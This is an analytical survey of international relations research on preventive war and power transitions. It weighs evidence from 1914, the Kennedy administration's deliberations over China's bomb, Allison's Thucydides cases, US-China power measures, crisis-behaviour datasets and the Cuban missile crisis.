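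This protection does not exist until the rival can retaliate. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the period before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He thought the United States could deter an attack, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He considered going to war but decided against it. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, which can operate even when power is not shifting. If two rivals spend 12 per cent of their combined resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them would do better by fighting.

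### Germany and Russia in July 1914

In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, made harsh demands on Serbia, which had Russian support. Within six weeks of the killing, most of Europe's great powers were at war. German leaders believed Russia's military was growing dangerously strong. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders feared this would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire.

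Russia had a reason to promise restraint in the Balkans, since doing so might have removed the motive for attacking it while it was still relatively weak. Fearon thinks nobody would have bothered to propose such a deal because the promise was so plainly unenforceable. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more assertive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. The lack of an offer fits the model well but is weak evidence for it, because the diplomatic record would look the same if the governments had never thought of such a bargain.

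Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the war in 1914. A.J.P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fritz Fischer's school argues that Germany wanted the war, while others have used 1914 as the standard example of a war that no leader wanted. Fearon argues that fear of Russian growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands. He therefore doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war, and thinks it worked together with other causes, such as uncertainty about what each side would do.

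The evidence of German hopes is a reason to doubt that Berlin wanted a war with Russia no matter what. It is weaker evidence against a preventive gamble, because Germany would gain if Russia backed down and could fight before its own position worsened if Russia did not. But Germany's fear of Russia was older than the crisis, so it cannot explain why war came that summer. The advantage of striking first does not explain much of the timing either. Fearon notes that the same military technology had existed during the preceding peace, and that leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis.

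### Whether declining states start the wars

In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland generalises from cases like this one. His dynamic differentials theory considers both the current gap in power between states and how they expect it to change. He predicts that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power when it is in decline. The danger grows if its leaders think the decline will be deep and unavoidable. They may think so when a rival has a larger economy or greater potential, such as more people and resources, even if its army is still weaker.

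The number of great powers also matters in this theory. If there are several, a declining state needs a large military lead before it attacks, because it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it may attack when it is equal to its rival, or sometimes when it is weaker.

Copeland thinks theories that blame the rising state for war have a logical problem. A state that is still rising can get more, and get it more easily, by waiting, so it should not want to fight yet. He reports that declining powers brought on all seven major wars he counts before 1900, and that German leaders began both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining. He finds a similar pattern in the early Cold War, when the side that foresaw its decline started the dangerous crises.

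The striking result of nine wars out of nine depends on how one describes each war. Powell quotes Hitler telling his commanders in 1939 that the aim was to expand Germany's living space in the East. On that evidence, it looks like a war of conquest, even if Hitler also worried about Germany's future strength. Most great powers are declining relative to another state, so a historian who knows which state attacked can usually find a decline to explain the attack.

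Copeland's list, like Mearsheimer's count of great-power wars, omits the peaceful cases. If great powers had faced serious decline 90 times and started nine wars, declining states would have begun every war, but 90 per cent of declines would have passed without one.

A statistical test can include those cases. Researchers had found such tests difficult because the mechanism depends on the future power that leaders expect, while most data record the power that states already have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war, and finds that the forecast helps to predict attacks. The more likely a state is to win in the future, the more likely the other state in the pair is to start a war against it now. This supports the mechanism more directly than a list of wars does. Still, a forecast made by researchers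 may differ from what leaders believed at the time, and the risk of war can remain very small even when it increases. The finding also doesn't settle whether wars cluster around the moment when a rising state overtakes the leading one.

### The attack on China that the United States did not make

The United States faced a possible power shift of this kind in the early 1960s, when China was building its first nuclear weapon. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration seriously explored an attack. One official recalled President Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the defence secretary a study of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. *The United States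 and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that the options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. Kennedy also hoped for Soviet help, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rebuffed the approach that summer.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then examined the assumptions behind these plans. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future. American forces could reach China, while China could not reach the United States, and he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious. The bomb might still bring China political influence, but he thought Washington could offset much of this by reassuring its friends in the region.

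In April 1964 he compared four ways of attacking: an American air raid, a raid by Taiwan's air force, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese commandos. Success would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But the United States might not know where all the targets were, and even a successful attack would gain only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An unprovoked attack would also damage America's standing abroad.

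McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, did not accept this analysis and thought a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought the planner had given too little weight to how an attack would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. But in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers, including Bundy, opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, though they were still interested in joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb contained enriched uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, which suggests they were right to doubt that every target could be found.

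The commitment model can explain this restraint, since the planner expected a small shift in power, a short delay and a risk of damaging retaliation. Kennedy expected a much larger shift and was more inclined to use force, as the model predicts. But he died in November 1963, probably without seeing the October study, and it is unclear how much of the planner's work President Johnson read. The president also faced an election and wanted to avoid war with China, so the documents cannot show that calculations about future power decided the matter.

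On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States could not enforce that promise, and relied on its much larger arsenal to deter an attack. It also worked with its allies to keep advanced technology out of the Chinese programme, which took far fewer resources than bombing China would have.

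## Whether power transitions lead to war

Researchers have tried to count both the wars and the peaceful power transitions that Copeland's list omits. They look for pairs of states that drew level in power and check which of them fought. Most start from a theory that the American political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958).

### Why equals might fight

Organski argued against balance-of-power theory, which holds that equal power keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning a war. In this theory, a state much stronger than its neighbours may be tempted to attack them, so they should form alliances to restore the balance.

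Organski thought war was more likely when rival states were about equal in power. He pictured the international system as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below it. The dominant state has shaped the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. Some great powers are satisfied with these rules, but others grew strong after the rules were set and think they deserve more. These dissatisfied states are too weak to fight the dominant state while it is far ahead. War becomes likely when one of them reaches parity, which Organski's successors define as 80 per cent of the dominant state's power. Organski thought states reached parity mainly by industrialising. He expected sudden shifts in power to become rarer once every state had industrialised, and thought scholars would then need a new theory.

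Robert Gilpin reached a similar conclusion in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). According to the summary in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, he argued that states grow at different rates until territory, rules and prestige no longer match the distribution of power, and the leading state finds its position ever more expensive to defend. A hegemonic war then settles who will lead and write the next set of rules. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*, the political scientist Jack Levy praises Gilpin's book but notes that it never led to a sustained programme of tests. Nearly all the statistical evidence therefore concerns Organski's version.

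The bargaining example from the previous section suggests that neither equality nor inequality causes war by itself. Arvia and Belmar dispute a province worth 10, and a war costs each of them 1. Suppose Belmar receives a fifth of the revenue, worth 2. If its chance of winning is 0.2, a war is worth only 1 to it, so it keeps the peace. If its chance rises to 0.5, a war is worth 4, and it will fight unless Arvia gives it a larger share. But if Belmar already received half the revenue, worth 5, equality would give it no reason to fight. A state in this example is dissatisfied when it receives less than a war would be worth to it, and Arvia can prevent war by conceding more, as long as both sides trust the new terms to last.

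Organski and his followers have not agreed on who starts the war or when. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it caught up. After a larger study in 1980, he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks after overtaking. A 2000 book by later members of the school includes passages supporting each view. Levy raises the same objection as Copeland, that a rising challenger would do better to wait and the dominant state has more reason to attack early. The school answers that a preventive war would break the dominant state's own rules and upset its allies. Levy doubts this, since allies who like the existing order should fear a new dominant power more than a broken rule. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, suggests that a dominant state may also fail to act because it finds it hard to identify its future challenger, especially one that is accommodating while weak.

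### What the tests found

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler studied great powers from about 1860 to 1975, measuring power by gross national product. They divided the years into periods of about two decades and looked at pairs of contenders, meaning states strong enough to compete for the leading position. No pair fought when one side was clearly stronger, or when the two were equal but neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, war followed in five of ten cases.

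Half is a high rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of ten runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. The cases also overlap, because the study covered only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), so at least two of the five pairs must have fought in the same one. Chan argues, and Levy agrees, that the first two wars do not belong in the test because none of the states involved was challenging Britain or the global order.

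In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992), Woosang Kim applied the theory to the period before industrialisation. Kim measured power from 1648 to 1815 by army size, population and sea power, and added the support each state could expect from its allies. War was most likely when the two sides were roughly equal, which supports the claim that parity is dangerous. But because Kim counts allies, a state can reach parity in a month by signing a treaty, whereas Organski described slow growth. Kim also leaves Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire off the list of great powers, partly because figures for their navies were hard to find, though these states fought many of the period's wars.

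In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke asked whether the theory also applies to weaker states. He treated Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America as having smaller hierarchies, each with a local leader and local challengers. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in these regions too, although the size of the effect varied, probably because the regions differed in economic development. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy had already singled out this multiple-hierarchy model as a progressive development, meaning one that extends a theory to new facts rather than shielding it from known contrary evidence.

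A later study casts doubt on the regional results. Gibler (2017) argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that neighbouring states tend to enter the international system together, and that their relative strength then changes little. Former colonies that become independent in the same decade, for example, may be about equally strong but quarrel because their borders are unsettled. Once Gibler controlled for the conditions under which states had entered the system, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between parity and wars either. This weakens the case that parity itself is dangerous, but it applies less to the rare great powers that do overtake each other, since the argument depends on relative power changing little.

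*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) is the most direct attack on power transition theory. It found that power transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that they more often result from wars than cause them. A defeated state loses territory, people and industry, so its rivals can overtake it without growing any faster than before. If the war usually comes first, a study that records a war and a transition in the same twenty years may have cause and effect reversed.

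In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow (2010) extended this work to 94 wars since 1648 and found that rising and dominant powers had fought each other in only two: the French war against Spain that England joined, and China's intervention against American forces in Korea in 1950. However, this result depends heavily on his categories. He classifies Germany as an established great power from 1871, and he lists France as the dominant power until 1815, the United States from 1917, and no one in between. No war between 1815 and 1917 could therefore have counted as a clash between a rising and a dominant power, yet Organski's school took most of its evidence from this period.

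The same data suggest that dominant powers may be the most likely to start wars. By one of Lebow's counts, they started 24 wars in 247 years of dominance, or about ten per century, compared with four or five per century for rising powers and about four for other great powers. Another passage in the article gives only 21 wars for dominant powers and 16 for rising ones. On those figures, rising powers would start wars less often than other great powers, but dominant powers would still have the highest rate.

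| Study | Period and cases | Measure of power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | About 1860–1975, pairs of contenders | Gross national product | War in five of ten overtakings, none otherwise |
| Kim | 1648–1815, pairs of naval great powers | Army, population and sea power, with allies | War more likely near equality |
| Lemke | Minor powers in four regions | Strength within the local hierarchy | Parity and dissatisfaction go with war, unevenly |
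| Lebow and Valentino | European and wider great-power system since 1648 | Total output multiplied by population | Transitions rare, mostly peaceful, often caused by war |
| Gibler | 1816–2001, pairs of states | Differences in capability | No link with war |

### How the measure changes the answer

Many of these disagreements are about how to measure power. Chan, in *So What about a Power Shift*, complains that scholars have tried to measure power without agreeing on what it is. The most common measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War research project. It takes each state's share of the compared states' combined population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel, then averages the six shares.

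Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, showed that averaging each state's shares of a group's total resources can create transitions that never happened. Suppose that the group has only two states and the index uses only population and steel. Arvia has 40 million people and makes 70 million tonnes of steel, while Belmar has 60 million people and makes 30 million tonnes. Arvia has 40 per cent of the people and 70 per cent of the steel, so it scores 55, and Belmar scores 45. If a third state with 20 million people and 200 million tonnes of steel joins the group, Arvia's score falls to about 28 and Belmar's to 30. Belmar now ranks above Arvia, although neither has changed, because the newcomer's steel output greatly reduces Arvia's lead in share of steel.

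Kadera and Sorokin recommend multiplying the shares and taking a root, instead of adding them and dividing. In the example, this puts Arvia about 25 per cent ahead of Belmar with or without the third state. They found that the ordinary index produced false transitions, missed real ones, misdated others and created spurious links between transitions and conflict.

The choice of states also matters. Organski and Kugler found their pattern only among contenders, whereas Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama later found it among all major powers. The two teams had used different methods and measures too, so nobody could tell which difference explained their conflicting results. In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* (1997), de Soysa, Oneal and Park repeated the later study with both the composite index and gross domestic product (GDP), the total value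 of what a country produces, and varied the list of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended a good deal on the measure and the list.

Lebow and Valentino measure power by multiplying output by population, which favours populous countries. On this measure, Lebow finds that Russia led Europe from the early 1700s, throughout the period when most people considered first France and then Britain the leading power. He attributes the difference between measured and perceived power to how states spend their money. Frederick the Great of Prussia, for example, spent about three quarters of his state's income on the army. If leaders respond to the power they perceive, researchers who measure power by output alone will look for wars in the wrong decades.

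### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known version of the theory outside universities is the "Thucydides's Trap", which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison presented in *Destined for War* (2017). The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France with Germany since 1990.

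Twelve of the sixteen cases on Allison's list ended in war. That is 75 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 48 to 93 per cent. But the figure depends on which cases are listed. Allison's project invites readers to propose more cases, so the list is not final, and historians are more likely to remember that a state "threatened to displace" another if the two then fought. If the project had missed ten peaceful cases, the share would fall to 46 per cent.

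The early cases also need to be compared with how often great powers fought in general. According to Lebow, great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 per cent in the eighteenth and 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914. The Belfer Center counts the wars between the Habsburg and Ottoman empires from 1526 to 1699 as one case. Over 170 years in that period, most pairs of powerful neighbours would have fought at some point, whether or not one was rising.

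Critics reject several of Allison's codings. Allison presents the First World War as a struggle between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy replies that the naval race was practically over by 1912 and that German leaders mostly feared Russia. Chan argues that Germany wanted to dominate continental Europe in both world wars rather than take Britain's place in the world. Levy also cites William Thompson's objection that Allison mixes contests for a region with contests for the whole system, which may carry different risks.

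The war between Japan and the United States is the hardest case to defend as a power transition. Writing in Washington Monthly, Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins put Japan's output in 1941 at one eleventh of America's. Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which Lebow uses elsewhere, put it closer to a fifth, but that is far from parity. Japan attacked after the United States had cut off its oil and scrap metal. Lebow and Tompkins add that Thucydides never called the Peloponnesian War inevitable. The Greek verb he used means that Sparta was under pressure to fight, and they think it could have chosen not to.

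Some of the peaceful cases are doubtful for the same reason. The Soviet economy never came close to America's in size, so the Cold War may not have been a power transition either. Removing it would raise the share of cases that ended in war. Arguing over single cases is therefore unlikely to settle how dangerous transitions are, but it shows that few of the sixteen closely fit the theory.

In the file's account, one such rivalry, between Portugal and Spain, ended peacefully. After Columbus's first voyage, both crowns claimed the lands he had found. Pope Alexander VI drew a line through the Atlantic and gave Spain everything to the west. Portugal rejected the line, and in 1494 the two moved it further west in the Treaty of Tordesillas. The treaty held even after it became clear that Spain had the better half of the Americas. The Belfer Center attributes this partly to exhaustion, since the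 two had fought to a stalemate in the 1470s, and partly to the threat of excommunication, which could have damaged either king's claim to rule.

### How Britain made room for the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. Relations between the two had often been dangerous. In the *Trent* affair of 1861, during the American Civil War, an American warship stopped a British mail ship and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded the envoys' release and sent troops to Canada, and the American government gave in.

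By the end of the century Britain was making the concessions. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of a tribunal on Alaska's border voted with the Americans against Canada. Britain also reduced its naval forces in the Caribbean. Judged against the five signs of realist behaviour, Britain let its rival grow and negotiated the terms of that growth.

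Chan regards the peaceful transition from Britain to the United States as evidence against Organski's theory as well as Allison's. Levy thinks it is a problem only for Allison, because Organski expected war only from dissatisfied challengers. Levy finds it plausible that the United States accepted the liberal order and merely wanted a bigger share. Organski's followers also mention the two countries' similar political institutions, America's distance from European quarrels and the profits that British investors made in America.

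This defence would be stronger if anyone had measured American satisfaction beforehand. The United States threatened war over another country's border, which suggests it was not especially satisfied, and if historians infer its satisfaction from the peace, they cannot then use it to explain the peace. Researchers have tried to measure satisfaction by the similarity of two states' alliances and by the interest rates at which they can borrow, but Levy reports serious objections to both. Alliances are a particularly problematic measure because states often choose them in response to a rivalry that has already begun.

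Dissatisfaction may also have more to do with rank than with wealth or safety. Lebow classified 58 per cent of the motives behind the 94 wars as standing, meaning a state's position relative to others, and only 18 per cent as security. These figures rest on his own reading of what leaders wanted, and leaders often want several things at once. But if he is roughly right, an established power may give up little by granting recognition. The canal and Alaska settlements gave Washington a position in its own hemisphere that Britain could no longer have defended with reasonable effort.

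A realist would say that Britain acted as it did because Germany was rising, and this nearer threat made American friendship valuable. The timing only partly supports this, because Germany passed its first two big naval laws in 1898 and 1900, early enough to influence Britain's later concessions but after it had accepted arbitration over Venezuela. Britain was already worried about France, Russia and its isolation in Europe before those laws. The peace therefore probably had several causes, and a leading state with no other dangerous rivals might be less generous.

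### Evidence from East Asia

Nearly all these cases are European or involve a European power. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang examine about 1,500 years of East Asian history. They find that almost every change of regime before the twentieth century began with an internal challenge, and they attribute long periods of stability to a shared understanding of each country's rank.

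The fall of China's Ming dynasty in 1644 does not fit power transition theory. A rebel army captured Beijing, and then the Manchus, a people from the north-east with a far smaller population, moved in and founded the Qing dynasty. Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 does not fit the theory either. The Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi meant to go on and conquer China, but Japan was not close to parity with China, which had several times its population. The war ended with a Japanese withdrawal.

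This record does not show that parity is safe, because China was usually so much larger than its neighbours that parity seldom arose, and Organski would expect peace under those conditions. A more useful case is China's Song dynasty and the Liao, a northern empire of comparable military strength. To end years of war, the Song agreed in a treaty of 1005 to pay the Liao silver and silk every year, and the two emperors addressed each other as equals. The peace lasted more than a century.

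### Are the United States and China in a transition?

The answer varies widely with the measure. The table uses the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, published in October of that year, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military spending in 2024.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 63 |
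| GDP adjusted for local prices | 134 |
| GDP per head at market exchange rates | 15 |
| Military spending at market exchange rates | 31 |
| GDP multiplied by population | about 260 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | about 10 |

The last two rows start from the same GDP at market rates. Lebow and Valentino multiply it by population because they see people as a source of strength. The American political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies it by output per head because, in his view, a poor population consumes most of what it produces and leaves little for the state to use abroad. Using the first measure, Lebow dates China's overtaking of the United States to the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed it and it led to no war. By the second measure, a transition is decades away, if it ever comes.

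Under the 80 per cent rule, China has not reached parity at market exchange rates, but it passed that point years ago on figures adjusted for local prices. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as machinery, oil and influence, while local prices are a better guide to how many soldiers and ships it can pay for at home. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kitchen recommends assessing each domain separately, since a state may lead in shipbuilding and trail in finance.

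Forecasts have China overtaking the United States later than the price-adjusted figures do. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews 2022) projected an index with several dimensions under 29 scenarios. China overtook the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. Because the scenarios are not equally likely, that share, about 90 per cent, is not the probability that China will overtake by then.

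Scholars also disagree about what China wants. Chan argues that it has mostly accepted the existing order, and that the United States has often tried to revise it. Tadeusz Kugler, another contributor to DiCicco and colleagues' roundtable, responds by listing Chinese actions, including building the world's second-largest navy, expanding the nuclear arsenal and seizing positions in the South China Sea. These actions show growing ambition, but Organski's theory is about the rules of the international order, and a state can want control of nearby waters without wanting to rewrite the rules of world trade.

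### The danger of a rise that stalls

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Beckley argue that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth slows. If it believes that its best years are ending and its rivals are closing in, it loses its reason to wait and may try to take what it can. Their examples include Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. This applies the logic of preventive war to the challenger, and it implies that successfully slowing China's growth could increase the risk of war in the short run.

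China's GDP at market rates fell from about three quarters of America's in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2025, and its population has been shrinking since 2022. But much of the fall in the ratio came from a weaker currency and prices rising quickly in the United States and hardly at all in China. By official figures, China's real output still grew by about 5 per cent a year, roughly twice as fast as America's. So it is uncertain whether China has stalled, and its leaders' beliefs about this matter more than the figures.

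Some powers have also stalled without attacking anyone. Japan was catching up with the United States until about 1990, then stagnated for decades and remained peaceful. The Soviet Union stagnated in the 1980s, withdrew from Afghanistan and let its eastern European allies break away. Neither case closely resembles China, since Japan was an American ally and the Soviet leadership had chosen reform. But both belong in any count of how often stalled powers go to war.

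### How much risk parity adds

Chan concludes that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy agrees but adds that they could still make war much more likely, as smoking does with lung cancer. Kim's results suggest how large the effect could be. The estimated probability of war rises from 62 per cent for the most unequal pair of states in the data to 96 per cent for a perfectly equal pair. Both figures are very high because the calculation sets every other influence to zero. The coefficient implies that the odds of war rise about fourteenfold, so a 1 per cent chance of war between two states in a given period would become about 13 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent chance would become about 1.4 per cent.

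Kim's estimate is among the more favourable to the theory, and his pairs were not independent, because many of them were involved in the same wars. If his estimate holds today, parity would raise the risk of war considerably, but peace would still be the likely outcome. The studies also count only wars and military disputes, so they would miss a return to realist behaviour through faster arming or bans on technology sales. They contain almost no evidence about rivals that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons. If the Cold War counts as a transition, it is a single peaceful case, and that is compatible with almost any level of risk.

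## What states do during crises and after them

People who believe that great powers return to realist behaviour in a crisis predict that governments will threaten, arm and strike while the danger lasts, and that they will carry on this way afterwards instead of writing new rules. The first prediction could be true and the second false, because leaders who have come close to war may want an agreement that makes the next crisis safer.

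Much of the evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which began in 1975. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) brings together its findings. The project's *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Because a crisis usually involves more than one state, the data contain 1,131 cases of a government in crisis. The codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003), explains how researchers record each crisis, including its trigger, how violent it became and whether it ended in an agreement, in a unilateral act or by fading away.

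The coders count a crisis as having reduced tension if its main adversaries did not have another crisis within five years. This is a rough measure, since two rivals that spend those years racing to arm get the same code as two that sign a treaty. The code for how a crisis ended can also mislead. In November 1983 a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet officials, and the coders record that this crisis faded when the exercise ended. Four years later the two sides signed a treaty to give up their intermediate-range missiles. Whether that treaty counts as a result of the crisis depends on how long a delay one allows.

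### The first moves

At the start of a crisis, a government that holds back makes its promises more believable but may look weak. If it attacks early, it looks strong, but its rival will doubt its later promises and may find it harder to back down in front of its own public and allies. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined how governments handle this dilemma, for a project supporting the American command in charge of nuclear forces. They studied three moves in each of all 300 crises from 1963 to 2019: the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply.

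When the stakes were low, the two sides in a crisis tended to copy each other, answering violence with violence and restraint with restraint. Restraint was safer for visibly strong challengers, and for either side when the adversary's allies or citizens would object to a disproportionate response. So not all governments use force as soon as a crisis begins. But the two sides copied each other less when the stakes were high, as when one side's survival was threatened, and the claim that great powers revert to realism is mainly about such crises. Many of the 300 crises also involved only minor powers.

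*From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) found, in preliminary data on crises from 1990 to 2015, that 64 per cent of governments matched the act that had started the crisis or responded more mildly. Governments have reason to be careful when they aren't sure who attacked them or why, and their most common response to covert or ambiguous acts was to de-escalate. They responded violently in only 9 of 34 such cases.

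However, the same ambiguity makes it harder to settle the dispute. States often act ambiguously through proxies, such as a militia they pay and arm, and proxies have their own aims. Wilkenfeld and Quinn estimate that a crisis without proxies has a 35 per cent chance of ending in a formal agreement, compared with 13 per cent for a crisis with them. Acting through a militia may therefore keep two great powers from fighting each other but make them less likely to reach a formal agreement.

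Few of these crises set great powers directly against each other. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book *Crises, War, and Diplomacy*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) select fifteen crises between major states since the 1830s. Seven, including July 1914, led to war between major states, and all seven came before the United States used nuclear weapons in 1945. Of the eight that ended without such a war, four came before then and four after. If nuclear weapons made no difference, four cases picked at random from the fifteen would all have ended without such a war only about 5 per cent of the time. But Vasquez and Owsiak chose the cases for what they could teach, and one of the four later cases is a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence for the argument that very destructive wars are easier to avoid.

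### When the same rivals meet again

*When Will They Ever Learn?* (Leng, 1983) compares how governments behaved from one crisis to the next in six pairs of states, each of which had gone through three crises in a row. Leng expected leaders to judge their strategy by how the last crisis had ended, and to interpret the result in realist terms. A government that had succeeded would repeat its strategy, while one that had failed would conclude that it had not shown enough power and resolve, and would bargain more coercively next time. Among states of roughly equal strength, failure was usually followed by more coercion, as Leng had predicted.

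This comes close to reversion, and it suggests a mechanism. If the loser decides it was too soft and the winner repeats the firmness that worked, two firm governments will confront each other in the next crisis. Leng later turned the finding into a set of formal games in *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng 1988), and argued that this way of learning is likely to have consequences that neither side wants. The evidence is thin, though, because eighteen disputes give only twelve steps from one crisis to the next, and both members of a pair share the same history.

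Michael Colaresi and William Thompson tested the idea on many more crises in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002). They found that the risk of war rises as the same two states go through more crises, and that rivalry is an important part of the pattern. The title refers to two possible explanations. Each crisis may make the next one worse ("hot hands"), as basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Or some pairs of states may be dangerous from the beginning and so keep having crises ("hot spots").

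An invented example shows how much the second explanation could account for. Suppose 100 pairs of states have a first crisis. Half are mild pairs, with a 5 per cent chance of war in any crisis and a 20 per cent chance of having another crisis afterwards. The other half are bitter pairs, with a 20 per cent chance of war and an 80 per cent chance of another crisis. The average chance of war in first crises is 12.5 per cent. By the third crisis, 2 mild pairs and 32 bitter pairs remain, and the average chance is about 19 per cent. The average risk has risen by half, although no government has learned anything or changed its behaviour. Leng's method is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same state across crises.

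How a crisis ends may also affect whether conflict returns. Mishali-Ram (2013), in *The Role of Intervention in Multi-Actor International Crises*, cites earlier research that found less later conflict after crises that ended in compromise. Compromise may reduce later conflict, or it may be more common in disputes that were easier to settle. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, argues that mediation helps states find terms in the short run but can make the peace less durable. A mediator may make a deal attractive by offering aid or applying pressure. When that influence fades and one side's demands grow, the deal no longer suits both sides. This is again a commitment problem, which the mediator has postponed but not solved.

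### Cuba, October 1962

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island the year before. Many more American missiles and bombers could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet ones could reach the United States, and fifteen of the American missiles were Jupiters in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. Missiles in Cuba would protect an ally and partly make up for the Soviet disadvantage. Soviet ships carried them in secret, and Soviet officials assured Washington that their aid to Cuba was defensive.

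An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. President Kennedy's advisers discussed air strikes and an invasion, but Kennedy chose to begin with a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. American forces then went on a higher alert than at any other time in the Cold War. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing its pilot. The same day, American destroyer crews dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

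By then the two leaders were already bargaining. Khrushchev had offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and had then also demanded that it remove the Jupiters. On the evening of the 27th, the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within a few months, provided Moscow kept quiet about it. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

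| Date | Conduct | Sign | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–October 1962 | The Soviet Union ships missiles to Cuba and denies it | Arms; concealment | Towards realism |
| 22–27 October 1962 | The United States blockades Cuba and prepares to attack the sites | Preventive action | Towards realism |
| 27–28 October 1962 | Each side agrees to remove missiles | Deals | Away from realism |
| November 1962 | Soviet crews uncover missiles on deck so that American ships and planes can count them | Concealment | Away from realism |
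| June–August 1963 | The two sign the hotline agreement and, with Britain, the test ban | Institutions | Away from realism |
| 1963–1969 | The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grows from under a hundred to about a thousand | Arms | Towards realism |

Within six months, the United States and the Soviet Union had moved both toward and away from concealment. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and then built up its arsenal at home. A researcher who stopped at 27 October 1962 would have recorded a strong return to realist behaviour, while one who looked only at August 1963 would have found cooperation growing under pressure.

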